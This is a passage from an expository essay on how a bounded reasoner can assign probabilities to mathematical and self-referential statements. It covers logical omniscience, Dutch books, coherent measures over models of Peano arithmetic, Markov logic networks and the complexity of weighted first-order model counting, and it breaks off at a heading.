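# How a bounded reasoner can assign probabilities to general and self-referential statements

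## What does it mean to give a probability to a logical statement?

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows, and it comes from limited computation. Someone who knows the definition of a prime number and is looking at a 400-digit number has all the information needed to determine whether it is prime, but still does not know the answer. Logicians, formal epistemologists (philosophers who study rational belief with mathematical tools) and researchers in agent foundations (the mathematical theory of idealised decision-makers) have all asked what probabilities such a reasoner should hold. They call it a bounded agent because it has limited time and memory for reasoning, and therefore does not know all the consequences of its beliefs. Two kinds of statement give it the most trouble. A general law of arithmetic covers infinitely many cases, so the agent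 cannot check them all. A statement about the agent's own probabilities or decisions may become true or false depending on what the agent comes to believe.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses the example of a computer to distinguish logical uncertainty from empirical uncertainty. The computer has an input wire and an output wire, and the observer knows the algorithm it runs. If the input depends on a coin toss that he did not see, his uncertainty about the output is empirical, and only looking at the coin will remove it. But the algorithm may instead compute whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even or odd. If he has never worked that digit out, his uncertainty is logical, and he can remove it by thinking longer, without any new observation.

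People often assign probabilities to mathematical statements. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, the mathematician Qiaochu Yuan (2016) points out that most of us would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about 1/10, even though the digit isn't random and nobody has proved that the ten digits occur equally often in π. He also gives the example that, before any divisibility tests, a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime is about 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Noticing that N ends in 3 raises this probability because it rules out divisibility by 2 and 5, though it adds no new fact about the world.

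### Why probability theory leaves no room for it

If A implies B, then B is true either with A or without it. The first case is just A, so P(B) = P(A) + P(B and not A), and hence P(A) ≤ P(B). Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If φ is true, it follows from the rules of arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ, and the agent must be at least as sure of φ as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. If φ is false, the same argument applies to its negation. The probability must therefore be 1 or 0, and it is a mistake to assign 10% because there are ten possible digits.

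The argument works for every theorem. Philosophers call the resulting condition logical omniscience, and it is a problem for theories of knowledge as well as theories of probability. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) gives an example from computer security, where an analyst wants to model an attacker who cannot factor a large number. In the standard models, the attacker knows all the consequences of what he knows, including the factors.

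The Dutch book argument of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti is a well-known reason not to dismiss the axioms of probability as wrong for bounded agents. In this argument, an agent's probability for φ is the price at which it will buy or sell a ticket that pays $1 if φ is true and nothing otherwise. A Dutch book is a set of trades at the agent's prices that loses it money however things turn out. For example, an agent that gives 60% to φ and 60% to not-φ will pay $1.20 for the two tickets and collect exactly $1.

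The argument is too strict when applied to logical facts. If the digit is a 7 and the agent sells the ticket for 10 cents, the buyer gains 90 cents in every logically possible circumstance. The trade is therefore a Dutch book, and the agent counts as irrational merely because it has not computed the digit. But the buyer could plan this trade only after computing the digit himself. Yuan calls the classical requirement much too strong for a reasoner who is not omniscient. A natural repair is to allow only bookies whose strategies a fast algorithm can produce. Logical induction, the theory that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, uses a repair of this sort.

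### Early attempts to relax omniscience

The statistician I. J. Good saw the conflict by 1950 and proposed weaker constraints for limited reasoners. He held that a probability may properly change because the reasoner has thought for longer, and he later called such changing degrees of belief "dynamic probability". In 1967, Ian Hacking tied the rules to what a person has worked out, so the inequality P(A) ≤ P(B) binds her only once she knows that A implies B. This removes the absurdity but, as Garrabrant and colleagues observe, it leaves open what the probabilities should be before anyone has proved the implication, which is when a bounded agent needs them.

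Daniel Garber approached the problem in 1983 through a puzzle about science. If a scientist is already certain of some evidence e, then P(e) = 1, and Bayes' theorem gives P(T given e) = P(T) for any theory T, so old evidence can never support a new theory. Yet Einstein was greatly encouraged in 1915 when general relativity accounted for an anomaly in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for decades. Garber answered that Einstein had learned a logical fact, that T implies e. For each such pair, Garber added the sentence "T implies e" to the agent's language and treated it as an unanalysed atom with its own probability. The main constraint is that an agent who accepts both T and "T implies e" must accept e.

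The philosopher David Corfield gives a numerical example in a comment under Yuan's post. A student has derived a formula for the curved surface area of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure of it. A friend then tells her that with the height set to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. She already knew the area of a ring, but not that her formula agreed with it. A correct formula would certainly pass this test. If she had assigned a 10% probability to the formula being wrong and still passing, her confidence rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

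The update is sensible, but the 10% was arbitrary, and Garber's constraints do not supply it. His agent also remains omniscient about propositional logic ("and", "or", "not"). Even this is a demanding assumption, because nobody knows a fast general method for recognising propositional tautologies.

A more radical approach is to add impossible worlds, in which some theorems fail. Standard models represent a proposition as a set of possible worlds, and a theorem has probability 1 because it is true in all of them. Once impossible worlds are added, a theorem can have a lower probability. In the version that Halpern and Pucella review, an impossible world is little more than a list of the formulas that are true there, and the list may contain both p and not-p. For any finite set of formulas, there is a model whose agent knows exactly those formulas, provided that the agent may disregard every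 possible world. As a result, no general law of knowledge holds in all such models.

The main difficulty arises when one assigns probabilities to these worlds. Elliott (2017), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, supposes that every maximal list of sentences, however inconsistent, describes some world (a maximal list contains each sentence or its negation, or both). A probability function has to cover overlaps and complements, so it must give a value to the overlap between the worlds where "it is raining" is true and the worlds where "it is windy" is true. But this overlap is not the set of worlds where "it is raining and it is windy" is true, since in some impossible worlds both parts are true and the conjunction is not. No sentence is true in exactly the worlds in the overlap. Elliott shows that inexpressible propositions like this one are at least as numerous as the expressible ones,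 so the model gives the agent a vast number of attitudes that no sentence could state. Restricting the worlds gets rid of these propositions, but it also brings back a strong form of the infallibility that the impossible worlds were meant to remove.

In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz doubts that impossible worlds correctly describe what goes wrong when a reasoner misses a logical consequence. Suppose a weak chess player makes a move that allows checkmate in two. If he gave some probability to an impossible situation in which the move was safe, Schwarz asks what that situation could be, perhaps one in which the opponent's bishop cannot move. The player knew every relevant fact about the position but did not put the facts together, so his problem is one of access, not ignorance. Schwarz would like a model of how agents store and retrieve information, but he concedes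 that a simple one may not exist. His account is persuasive as psychology, but it does not tell the player what odds to accept on the move's safety before he has calculated, and most of the mathematical work concerns questions of that kind.

### Sentences, theories and models

That work is usually done in arithmetic, where "follows from" has an exact meaning. The language has symbols for zero, successor (the next number), addition, multiplication and equality, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for every x" and "there is an x". A sentence is a formula with no free variables, so it makes a definite claim. A theory is a set of sentences used as axioms. Peano arithmetic (PA) consists of the elementary rules for successor, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of induction, by which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. "PA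 proves φ" means that φ has a finite derivation from these axioms. PA proves the result of every computation that halts, such as the calculation of any given digit of π, because the steps can be written out as a derivation.

A model of a theory is a collection of objects, with a meaning for each symbol, in which the axioms are true. The standard model of PA is the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on. To get a different model, we can add a new name c to the language, along with the axioms c > 0, c > 1, c > 2 and so on. The enlarged theory is consistent, because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the new axioms, and the standard model satisfies any finite number of them if c names a large enough number. By the completeness theorem, every consistent theory has a model, so the enlarged theory has one, and in it c is larger than every ordinary number. Logicians call such models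 nonstandard. A sentence that PA neither proves nor refutes is true in some models of PA and false in others.

General laws differ in how far computation can test them:

- A universal statement, or Π1 statement, has the form "for every x, φ(x)", where a computation can check each instance φ(n). Goldbach's conjecture is one: every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes.
- A Π2 statement has the form "for every x there is a y such that φ(x, y)", where a computation can check φ for any given pair. The twin prime conjecture is one: for every x there is a larger y such that y and y + 2 are both prime.

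A false Π1 statement has a counterexample among the ordinary numbers that PA can verify. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 statement, and any that it leaves undecided is true of the ordinary numbers and fails only in models with nonstandard counterexamples. PA can't generally verify a counterexample to a Π2 statement in this way. Finding another pair of twin primes confirms the twin prime conjecture for only finitely many more values of x, and a long search that finds none doesn't refute it, because the next pair may lie further on.

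### What PA cannot settle

Every formula can have a code number, which lets sentences of arithmetic talk about sentences. Write ⌜φ⌝ for the code of φ. The diagonal lemma states that for every formula ψ(x) with one free variable there is a sentence G such that PA proves

G ↔ ψ(⌜G⌝).

G is equivalent to the claim that G's own code has the property ψ. If ψ(x) is "no number codes a proof in PA of the sentence with code x", then G is equivalent to the claim that G is unprovable in PA. This claim is Π1 because a program can check whether a given number codes a PA proof of a given sentence.

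Kurt Gödel used this sentence in 1931. If PA is consistent, PA does not prove the sentence, so the sentence is true. By his first incompleteness theorem, in J. Barkley Rosser's slightly stronger form, any consistent theory that contains enough arithmetic, and whose axioms a program can list, leaves some sentence undecided. By the second incompleteness theorem, no such theory proves its own consistency. For PA, the unprovable sentence is Con(PA), the arithmetical statement that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 in PA.

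Alfred Tarski's theorem on truth, usually dated to 1936, shows that no formula True(x) of arithmetic makes True(⌜φ⌝) ↔ φ hold for every arithmetical sentence φ. If there were one, the diagonal lemma would turn "x is not true" into a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. The lemma also applies to a formula about an agent's probabilities, such as "the agent gives the sentence with code x a probability below 1/2", if arithmetic can define those probabilities.

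### Coherent probabilities are weights on models

Probabilities over sentences are coherent when they obey the probability axioms and give logically equivalent sentences the same value. Yuan states this as three conditions:

1. P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a trivially true sentence.
2. If φ and ψ are equivalent, P(φ) = P(ψ).
3. P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ).

Setting φ = ⊤ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1. For the assignment to be coherent with a theory T, every axiom of T must also have probability 1. Every theorem of T then has probability 1 too.

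The central theorem is that such an assignment is equivalent to a probability measure over the models of T, where P(φ) is the probability that φ is true in a model drawn at random. Any such measure immediately gives an assignment of this kind. The proof of the converse lists all sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on, and uses a tree that branches on whether each is true. The node "φ₁ true, φ₂ false" gets the weight P(φ₁ and not φ₂), and the other nodes get their weights in the same way. By Condition 3, the weight of a node equals the combined weight of its two successors, so the weights extend to a measure on infinite paths. A path that contradicts T does so after finitely many steps, at a node of weight 0. All the weight therefore falls on paths that are complete and consistent extensions of T, and each of these has a model.

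Papers usually credit the result to Jerzy Łoś and Haim Gaifman, though accounts differ on who came first. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) traces the study of such probabilities to a 1955 paper by Łoś and cites Gaifman's *Concerning measures in first order calculi* (1964) for the theorem. *Probabilities Over Rich Languages, Testing and Randomness* (Gaifman and Snir, 1982) credits Gaifman with the idea of using a full first-order language and describes Łoś's proposal as a later variant.

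The theorem allows a coherent agent to be unsure which model of PA is the right one. Suppose P is coherent with PA and P(Con(PA)) = 0.9. Models in which Con(PA) is true then have total probability 0.9. The remaining 0.1 falls on nonstandard models that contain an infinitely large "number" which, inside the model, satisfies the definition of a proof of 0 = 1. If the agent comes to accept Con(PA), it conditions on it and discards those models. The agent can never be unsure about the result of a finite computation, such as a digit of π, because the result is the same in every model and each possible answer therefore already has probability 0 or 1.

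Gaifman and Snir's framework leaves even fewer sentences uncertain. All its worlds share the ordinary natural numbers and the ordinary meanings of plus and times, and differ only in "empirical" predicates, such as "the nth toss yields heads". Gaifman and Snir also add an axiom for quantifiers, in effect what is now called Gaifman's condition, which ties the probability of a general law to the probabilities of its instances. Every purely arithmetical sentence, including Goldbach's conjecture, then has probability 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. This does no harm in a theory of learning from coin tosses, but it doesn't help a mathematician who wants odds on Goldbach's conjecture.

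### Approaching coherence by computation

No program can compute a coherent P for PA, even approximately. Suppose a program could estimate P to within 1/4 for any sentence. We could then write a second program, D, that uses the first to estimate P("D outputs 1"), then outputs 0 if the estimate is at least 1/2 and 1 otherwise. (D can refer to its own code by the method used to prove the diagonal lemma.) D halts, so PA proves what D outputs. If D outputs 1, then P("D outputs 1") = 1, so the estimate is at least 3/4 and D outputs 0. If D outputs 0, then P("D outputs 1") = 0, so the estimate is at most 1/4 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictory.

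A program can instead approach a coherent assignment in stages. *Inductive Coherence* defines an approximation scheme as a program M that takes a stage number n and a sentence φ and returns a rational number Mₙ(φ) between 0 and 1. If Mₙ(φ) converges to P(φ) for every φ as n grows, P is computably approximable. M may revise its estimates any number of times. If P is coherent, M cannot in general indicate when an estimate will stay within 1/4 of its limit, because P would then be computable to within 1/4 after all.

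Convergence by itself barely constrains the estimates made along the way. The essay *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments* separates a logical prior, which is an assignment of degrees of belief to sentences that is usually required to be coherent, from the problem of making predictions under time limits, which can be framed as finding a quickly computable function that predicts a slower one. A scheme with a coherent limit approximates a logical prior but may still predict very badly. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a program prg and the claims prg(7) = 0 and prg(7) = 1, which cannot both be true. A scheme could give 100% to both until it finished running prg on 7, then correct itself and still converge to a coherent limit.

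## How do weighted formulas over a finite domain yield probabilities?

No program can compute coherent probabilities for every sentence of PA. But a program can compute coherent probabilities if the agent reasons only about a fixed finite set of objects, because there are then finitely many possible worlds and the program can list them all. Once each world has a probability, the probability of a sentence is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds in which it is true.

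Markov logic is a method for choosing the probabilities of the worlds. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, proposed it for databases about people, publications and the like, where most useful rules have exceptions. A Markov logic network is a list of pairs (Fᵢ, wᵢ), where Fᵢ is a first-order formula and wᵢ is a real number, its weight. Four steps turn the list into a probability distribution:

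1. Choose a finite set of names, one for each object, such as Anna and Bob.
2. Fill the places of every predicate with names in all possible ways. The results are called atoms. For Anna and Bob, "Smokes" gives two atoms, and "Friends", which has two places, gives four. A world makes each atom true or false, so these six atoms allow 2⁶ = 64 worlds.
3. Replace every formula with its instances (this step is called grounding). A "for every x" at the front of the formula disappears, and each name takes the place of x in turn. "There is a y" becomes a long "or" with one part for each name.
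4. Count the true instances of each formula in each world. If nᵢ(ω) is the count for formula i in world ω, the probability of the world is

P(ω) = exp(Σ wᵢ nᵢ(ω)) / Z,

where Z is the sum of the exponentials over all worlds, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

In Richardson and Domingos's running example, the rule that friendless people smoke has weight 2.3. Other things being equal, each friendless non-smoker makes a world about 10 times (e^2.3) less probable. The rule is false as a universal law, but it can still carry information because exceptions make a world less probable rather than impossible.

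The smallest interesting case has one object, A, and one formula, "if R(x) then S(x)", with weight 2. Three of the four worlds satisfy the formula and score e² = 7.39 each. The fourth, where R(A) is true and S(A) is false, scores e⁰ = 1. The scores sum to Z = 23.17, so the fourth world has probability 1/23.17, or about 0.043. If the agent learns that R(A) is true, two worlds remain, and the probability of S(A) is 7.39/8.39 = 0.881.

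### Names, objects and hard constraints

The construction assumes that different names stand for different objects (unique names) and that every object has a name (domain closure). If the language has functions, such as "the mother of x", the agent must also know all their values in advance.

Domain closure can add a lot to what the agent knows. In an example adapted from *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI* (Belle, 2023), somebody is Bob's friend, Carol is not, and nobody is their own friend. Alice must be Bob's friend if Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people, but she may or may not be if there may be infinitely many others.

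Richardson and Domingos show how to relax these assumptions while the domain stays finite. They add an equality predicate and its axioms to handle an agent's uncertainty about whether two names refer to the same person, so "Anna = Bob" gets a probability like any other atom. If the agent doesn't know how many unnamed objects there are, they put a probability on each possible number up to some maximum, build a network for each, and average the answers.

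A formula with infinite weight is a hard constraint, and any world that violates it has probability 0. To see why, suppose that every formula in a knowledge base has the same weight w, that the formulas have k instances in total, and that some world satisfies them all. Such a world scores e^(kw), and the score of any other world is smaller by a factor of at least e^w. As w grows, the total probability of the violating worlds approaches 0, and the satisfying worlds share the rest equally. In the limit, a sentence has probability 1 exactly when it follows from the knowledge base over the chosen domain, so ordinary logic on a finite domain is a limiting case of Markov logic.

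With finite weights, a knowledge base that contradicts itself still yields a well-defined probability distribution. Richardson and Domingos asked four volunteers to describe a university department in logical formulas and merged the results into a list of 96. The list was inconsistent, so in ordinary logic it would have implied every sentence. In a Markov logic network built from it, the most probable worlds are the ones where the true instances of the formulas have the greatest total weight.

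### Two ways to weight the same law

Suppose there are ten objects and one predicate, P, and the agent wants to give the generalisation "all x are P" a weight of 2. This could mean two things.

Under *instance weighting*, the weight goes on P(x), so each true instance adds 2 to the exponent. A world in which k objects are P scores e^(2k). The sum Z factors into (1 + e²)¹⁰, so the objects are independent and each is P with probability 7.39/8.39 = 0.881. The probability that all ten are P is 0.881¹⁰, or about 0.28. With 100 objects, that probability falls to about 3 in a million.

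Under *sentence weighting*, the weight applies to the whole sentence "for every x, P(x)", which counts at most once per world because it is either true or false there. It is true in one of the 1,024 worlds, which scores 7.39, and the other 1,023 score 1 each. The probability of the law is therefore 7.39/(1023 + 7.39), or about 0.007.

Richardson and Domingos's procedure produces instance weighting even for a formula that begins with "for every x", because grounding removes that quantifier before the weights apply. In *Symmetric Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, Beame, Gribkoff and colleagues (2014) let a formula contribute once for each way of filling its free variables, so a sentence, which has none, contributes once. Richardson and Domingos's system can also weight the whole sentence "all x are P" once if we add an atom Q, a hard constraint that Q is true exactly when all x are P, and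 a weight of 2 on Q.

The two weightings also respond differently to evidence, as the following probabilities for ten objects show.

| What the agent has observed | Next object is P (instance weighting) | All are P (instance weighting) | Next object is P (sentence weighting) | All are P (sentence weighting) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.881 | 0.281 | 0.503 | 0.007 |
| Five objects, all P | 0.881 | 0.530 | 0.583 | 0.192 |
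| Nine objects, all P | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.881 |
| One object, not P | 0.881 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 |

Instance weighting expresses a belief that P is common. The agent learns nothing about one object from another, and the law becomes more probable only because fewer objects are left that could break it. Sentence weighting expresses a belief about the law. Each confirming case makes the next one more likely, though only slightly at first, and a single counterexample returns the probability of P to exactly 1/2 for every unobserved object. Neither agent behaves much like a scientist, who would normally expect a law with one exception to hold in most other cases. An agent could weight both formulas and combine the two behaviours to some extent, but it would still have to choose the size of the weights.

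### Why a weight is not a probability

The same weight of 2 has produced probabilities of 0.881, 0.28 and 0.007. In the example with R and S, it gives the formula "if R(A) then S(A)" a probability of 22.17/23.17, or 0.957.

When the network contains a single formula that counts once, a weight of w multiplies the formula's odds by e^w. Its odds without the weight are the number of worlds where it is true against the number where it is false. The implication is true in three worlds and false in one, so a weight of 2, which multiplies the odds by about 7.39, raises them from 3:1 to about 22:1. The same weight raises the odds of the law about ten objects from 1:1023 to only about 1:138. To give the law an even chance, the agent would need a weight of ln 1023, or about 6.9. For 100 objects it would need about 69, and this dependence on the size of the domain is a problem when the size is unknown.

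Richardson and Domingos describe a weight as the log odds between a world where the formula is true and a world where it is false, other things being equal. Usually other things can't be equal, because formulas share atoms and changing the truth value of one formula changes others. A weight can also unintentionally change the probabilities of other sentences. In the example with R and S, adding the formula lowers the probability of R(A) from 0.5 to 0.36, because it makes one of the two worlds where R(A) is true improbable.

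It is therefore better to start with probabilities and derive the weights from them. The agent assigns each formula a probability, treats these probabilities as observed frequencies, and fits weights that reproduce them. Many distributions may match the chosen probabilities. Markov logic picks the one with maximum entropy, which is roughly the most even distribution they allow (Papai, Kautz and Stefankovic, 2013, *Reasoning Under the Principle of Maximum Entropy for Modal Logics*). This determines the remaining probabilities, but the agent still has to supply the initial ones.

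### Counting worlds without listing them

A domain of ten people with the predicates "Smokes" and "Friends" has 110 atoms and so about 1.3 × 10³³ worlds. The university database on which Richardson and Domingos tested their method had 2,707 names and more than four million atoms. Both have too many worlds to list, so a practical method must find the sums another way.

The general problem is weighted first-order model counting. Its input is a sentence Γ, a number n of objects, and two numbers for each predicate R, namely w(R) for each true atom and w̄(R) for each false one. The weight of a world is the product of these numbers over all its atoms. The weighted count of Γ is the sum of the weights of the worlds in which Γ is true:

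WFOMC(Γ, n, w, w̄) = Σ (over worlds ω where Γ is true) Π (over true atoms) w(R) × Π (over false atoms) w̄(R).

The probability of Γ is its count divided by the count for a trivially true sentence. The weights here are multiplied together, whereas Markov logic puts them in an exponent, so a Markov logic weight of 2 becomes a factor of e² ≈ 7.39.

Beame and colleagues review a translation from Markov logic into this form. For a formula φ(x) with factor f ≠ 1, the translation introduces a new predicate R, requires that R(x) or φ(x) be true for every x, and gives each true R atom the weight 1/(f − 1) and each false one the weight 1. If φ(a) is false, R(a) must be true and contributes 1/(f − 1). If φ(a) is true, R(a) may be true or false, and the two cases together contribute 1 + 1/(f − 1) = f/(f − 1), which is f times as much, as the original factor requires.

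In *Skolemization for Weighted First-Order Model Counting*, Van den Broeck, Meert and Darwiche (2013) show how much work a count can save. Their example is the rule "if x smokes and y is a friend of x, then y smokes", with all weights equal to 1. Suppose k of the n people smoke. No smoker can have a friend who does not smoke, so k(n − k) friendship atoms must be false, and the remaining n² − k(n − k) are free. There are C(n, k) ways to choose the smokers, where C(n, k) is the number of k-member subsets of n people, so the total is

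Σ (k from 0 to n) C(n, k) · 2^(n² − k(n − k)).

For two people, the sum is 16 + 16 + 16 = 48 of the 64 worlds, so the rule has probability 0.75. For ten people, the sum has only 11 terms.

The same idea works for every sentence with at most two variables. Suppose first that the sentence has only "for every" quantifiers, and sort the objects into types according to the atoms that involve one object alone, such as whether a person smokes. Once the types are settled, the conditions on Anna and Bob involve only the atoms that link Anna with Bob, and no other pair shares those atoms. The pairs are therefore independent and their counts multiply. Only the number of objects of each type matters, as the formula that Kůla, Kuang and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Weighted First-Order Model Counting with Bounded Treewidth Binary Evidence*, give for the count makes clear:

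Σ (over k₁ + … + kₚ = n) n!/(k₁! … kₚ!) · Π Wᵢ^(kᵢ) · Π rᵢᵢ^(kᵢ(kᵢ − 1)/2) · Π (i < j) rᵢⱼ^(kᵢkⱼ).

Here kᵢ is the number of objects of type i, Wᵢ is the weight of such an object's own atoms, and rᵢⱼ is the total weight of the permitted links between an object of type i and one of type j. In the smoking example, r is 4 for two smokers or two non-smokers, because both friendship atoms are free, and 2 for a mixed pair. The number of types p depends on the sentence, not on n, so the number of terms grows only polynomially with n.

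To handle statements with "there is", Van den Broeck and colleagues replace "there is an x such that φ(x, y)" with a new atom Z(y), and add conditions that still allow Z(y) to be true in some worlds where no such x exists. They add another atom, S(y), with weight 1 when true and −1 when false. S(y) can take either value only in those unwanted worlds, so their contributions cancel. The negative weights have no meaning as probabilities, but the final count is correct.

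### Where fast counting stops

The argument about pairs fails with three variables. "Friends of friends are friends" ties the pair Anna and Bob to the pairs Bob and Carol and Anna and Carol, so multiplying the counts for separate pairs no longer gives the total. Beame and colleagues showed that the difficulty extends beyond this method by constructing a three-variable sentence for which even unweighted counting is #P₁-complete. #P₁ is a class of counting problems in which a fast program can check each solution and the only input is a size n. A polynomial-time algorithm for that sentence would give one for every problem in the class, and few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

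Later work has extended two-variable logic without crossing this boundary. Kuusisto and Lutz (2018), in *Weighted model counting beyond two-variable logic*, allowed one condition of the form "every x has exactly one y such that ψ(x, y)". Ondřej Kuželka later extended the result to two-variable sentences with counting conditions ("exactly k", "at least k" and "at most k"). Sun, Klipfel and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast Model Counting Algorithm for Two-Variable Logic*, added conditions on remainders, such as "everyone has an even number of friends". They also reduced the running time for counting conditions, which is a power of n. The exponent now grows in proportion to the numbers k in the sentence instead of their squares.

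An ordering of the objects is especially relevant to mathematics. Stating that an order is transitive takes three variables, so researchers build the order into the counting problem as an axiom. Tóth, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted First-Order Model Counting over Ordered Domains*, give a polynomial-time algorithm for two-variable sentences with counting conditions and one linear order. The problem is #P₁-hard with two linear orders, but it can be solved in polynomial time if the sentence may use only the "next element" relation of the second order. *Weighted First Order Model Counting for Two-variable Logic with Axioms* (2025) contains a similar hardness proof for two acyclic relations.

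These results measure how computation time grows with n for a fixed sentence, but a bounded agent has to consider many sentences, some of them long. Beame and colleagues showed that when the sentence is part of the input, counting is #P-complete even with two variables, so it is as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of an arbitrary propositional formula. Just deciding whether a two-variable sentence is true in at least one world with n objects is NP-complete.

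Learning new facts can also destroy the symmetry that makes counting fast. Facts about single objects, such as "Anna smokes", don't cause this problem. Facts about pairs, such as a list of who is friends with whom, make the objects distinguishable, and conditioning on arbitrary facts about pairs is #P-hard even for two-variable sentences with only "for every". In 2025, Kůla and colleagues found an exception that depends on the graph linking any two objects that appear together in a known fact. If this graph has bounded treewidth, which means roughly that it stays close to a tree, the count is again polynomial in n. This condition can hold for a family tree but not for a dense social network.

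An agent that can't count exactly may sample worlds at random and use the fraction in which the sentence is true as its probability. Richardson and Domingos do this by repeatedly choosing an atom and resetting its truth value according to the atoms it shares formulas with. Beame and colleagues are sceptical of commonly used samplers because these don't guarantee samples from the right distribution. Beame and colleagues cite cases where the estimates were badly wrong.

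### Weighted formulas about what the agent knows

Markov logic can accommodate some statements about the agent itself. Papai and colleagues attach weights to formulas that contain an operator B, where Bp means that the agent knows p. The obvious approach is to treat Bp as one more atom and rule out the case where Bp is true and p is false, but this has a strange effect. Three combinations of p and Bp remain, and p is true in two of them, so p has probability 2/3 before anyone has given a reason to favour it. (The paper prints 1/3, which would be just as odd.)

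Papai and colleagues assign probabilities to whole situations instead. A situation consists of the actual truth values and the set of alternatives that the agent considers possible. For one proposition there are four situations, and p is true in two of them, which restores the probability of 1/2. The number of situations grows to about 69 billion for five propositions. Their method counts situations without listing them, in time exponential in the size of the formulas and the number of propositions. But B expresses only all-or-nothing knowledge or belief. No formula in this language can refer to the probability that the agent gives to p, and the harder problems of self-reference begin with formulas that do.

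### Arithmetic on a finite domain

The agent gets a coherent probability for every sentence of its language, and a program can compute it to any desired accuracy, given enough time. But none of the worlds is a model of PA, because in PA every number has a successor, no two numbers share one, and 0 is not the successor of anything. No finite set can satisfy all three conditions. To reason about arithmetic in this way, the agent must stop at some largest number N, treat plus and times as relations among the numbers from 0 to N, and enter their correct values as hard constraints. Plus and times each relate three numbers, so the agent also cannot state their general rules in the two-variable sentences whose worlds it could count quickly.

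On this domain, Goldbach's conjecture is a claim about even numbers up to N. Its probability is 1 if there is no counterexample in that range and 0 otherwise. The twin prime conjecture has probability 0 for every choice of N, because it requires a larger y for every x, and no number in the domain is larger than N. Euclid's theorem that there is always a larger prime also has probability 0 for every N, although PA proves it.

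The agent is also still logically omniscient. If the domain is large enough to contain the calculation of a digit of π, the hard constraints determine the digit, and each possible value again has probability 0 or 1. Giving the rules of arithmetic finite weights would let the agent be uncertain about the digit, but it would then also be uncertain whether 2 + 2 = 4.

The earlier self-referential program D outputs 1 exactly when the agent's probability for "D outputs 1" is below 1/2. Over the finite domain, the quoted sentence means "some number up to N codes a complete run of D that ends in 1". If the domain had room for both the code of D's run and the arithmetic needed to check it, the probability would match D's actual output, and the earlier contradiction would return. So the domain cannot have room for both. If the code itself is larger than N, no number in the domain codes the run, so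 the agent gives the sentence probability 0. D therefore outputs 1, and the agent is certain of something false about a program that halts.

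## What happens as the domain grows or becomes infinite?

An agent that reasons over a finite domain must choose the domain's size, and the problem often does not determine what that size should be. The choice would matter little if the probabilities converged as the domain grew, because any large enough domain would give nearly the same answers. In some cases they do converge, though the limits may not depend on the weights. In other cases they never converge.

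### The same weight in a larger domain

Take a property P of objects and a single proposition Q, and give every instance of "P(x) and Q" the weight 1. If Q is false, no instance is true, so each of the 2ⁿ ways to choose which objects are P scores 1. If Q is true, each object contributes a factor of 1 + e (e if it is P, 1 if it isn't). The probability of Q is therefore

(1 + e)ⁿ / ((1 + e)ⁿ + 2ⁿ).

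The probability of Q is 0.65 for one object and 0.998 for ten, although the agent has learned nothing about Q. With any other positive weight, it would also approach 1 as the number of objects grows, though at a different rate.

An obvious remedy is to divide the weight by n. The odds of Q are then ((1 + e^(1/n))/2)ⁿ to 1. As n grows, the odds tend to e^(1/2), so the probability of Q tends to about 0.62. With ten objects it is 0.625. A starting weight of w gives limiting odds of e^(w/2), so the limit still depends on the weight.

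But dividing the weight distorts the probability of P(x), which then tends to 1/2 as the domain grows, whatever w is, because the odds of P(x) are at most e^(w/n) to 1. Without the division, Q is almost certain in a large domain, and each object then has a probability of e/(1 + e) = 0.73 of being P.

In *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, Weitkämper (2021) proves similar results for a scaling method that Mittal and colleagues proposed in 2019. Their method divides a formula's weight by the largest number of instances in which any one of its atoms appears. For the formula "if P then R(x)", where P is now a single proposition, the probability of R(x) tends to 1/2 for every positive weight, with or without scaling. For "P and Q(x) and R(x, y)", the probability of Q(x) tends to 1 without scaling and to 1/2 with it. P appears in n² instances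 of this formula, each Q(x) in n and each R(x, y) in one, so no single divisor works for all three.

Weitkämper's solution is to let influence run in only one direction, as in relational logistic regression. Each weight then affects one kind of atom and needs only one divisor. Suppose each object is R with probability 1/2, and the log odds of Q(a) equal the proportion of objects that are R. The probability of "Q(a) and R(a)" is 0.37 with one object and 0.34 with two, and it tends to 0.31 as the number of objects grows. Limits of this kind do depend on the weights, and Weitkämper gives an algorithm for computing them. However, the agent can no longer use rules that feed back on themselves, such as "friends of friends are friends".

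Whether to scale the weight at all depends on what the rule means. In Weitkämper's example, how effective a student's teaching is plausibly depends on the proportion of his lessons that were good, so scaling fits. Whether he learns to read depends more on the number of good lessons, so scaling would be a mistake. Scaling also works poorly for general laws. A single exception reduces a world's weight only by a factor of e^(w/n), which tends to 1, so in a large domain the scaled weight barely distinguishes a law with no exceptions from a law with a few.

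Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, studied networks with one property P and one relation R, whose formulas combine only P(x), P(y) and R(x, y). In some of these networks, the probability of every first-order sentence tends to 0 or 1 as the domain grows. In others, every probability converges, but some limits lie strictly between 0 and 1. In still others, some sentence's probability has no limit. For some formulas, arbitrarily small changes to the weights can move a network between these cases, so an agent that estimated its weights from data could be unable to tell which case it was in. Dividing the weights by the domain size n removes this difficulty, but then every sentence's probability tends to 0 or 1 whatever weights the agent chose.

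### The zero-one law

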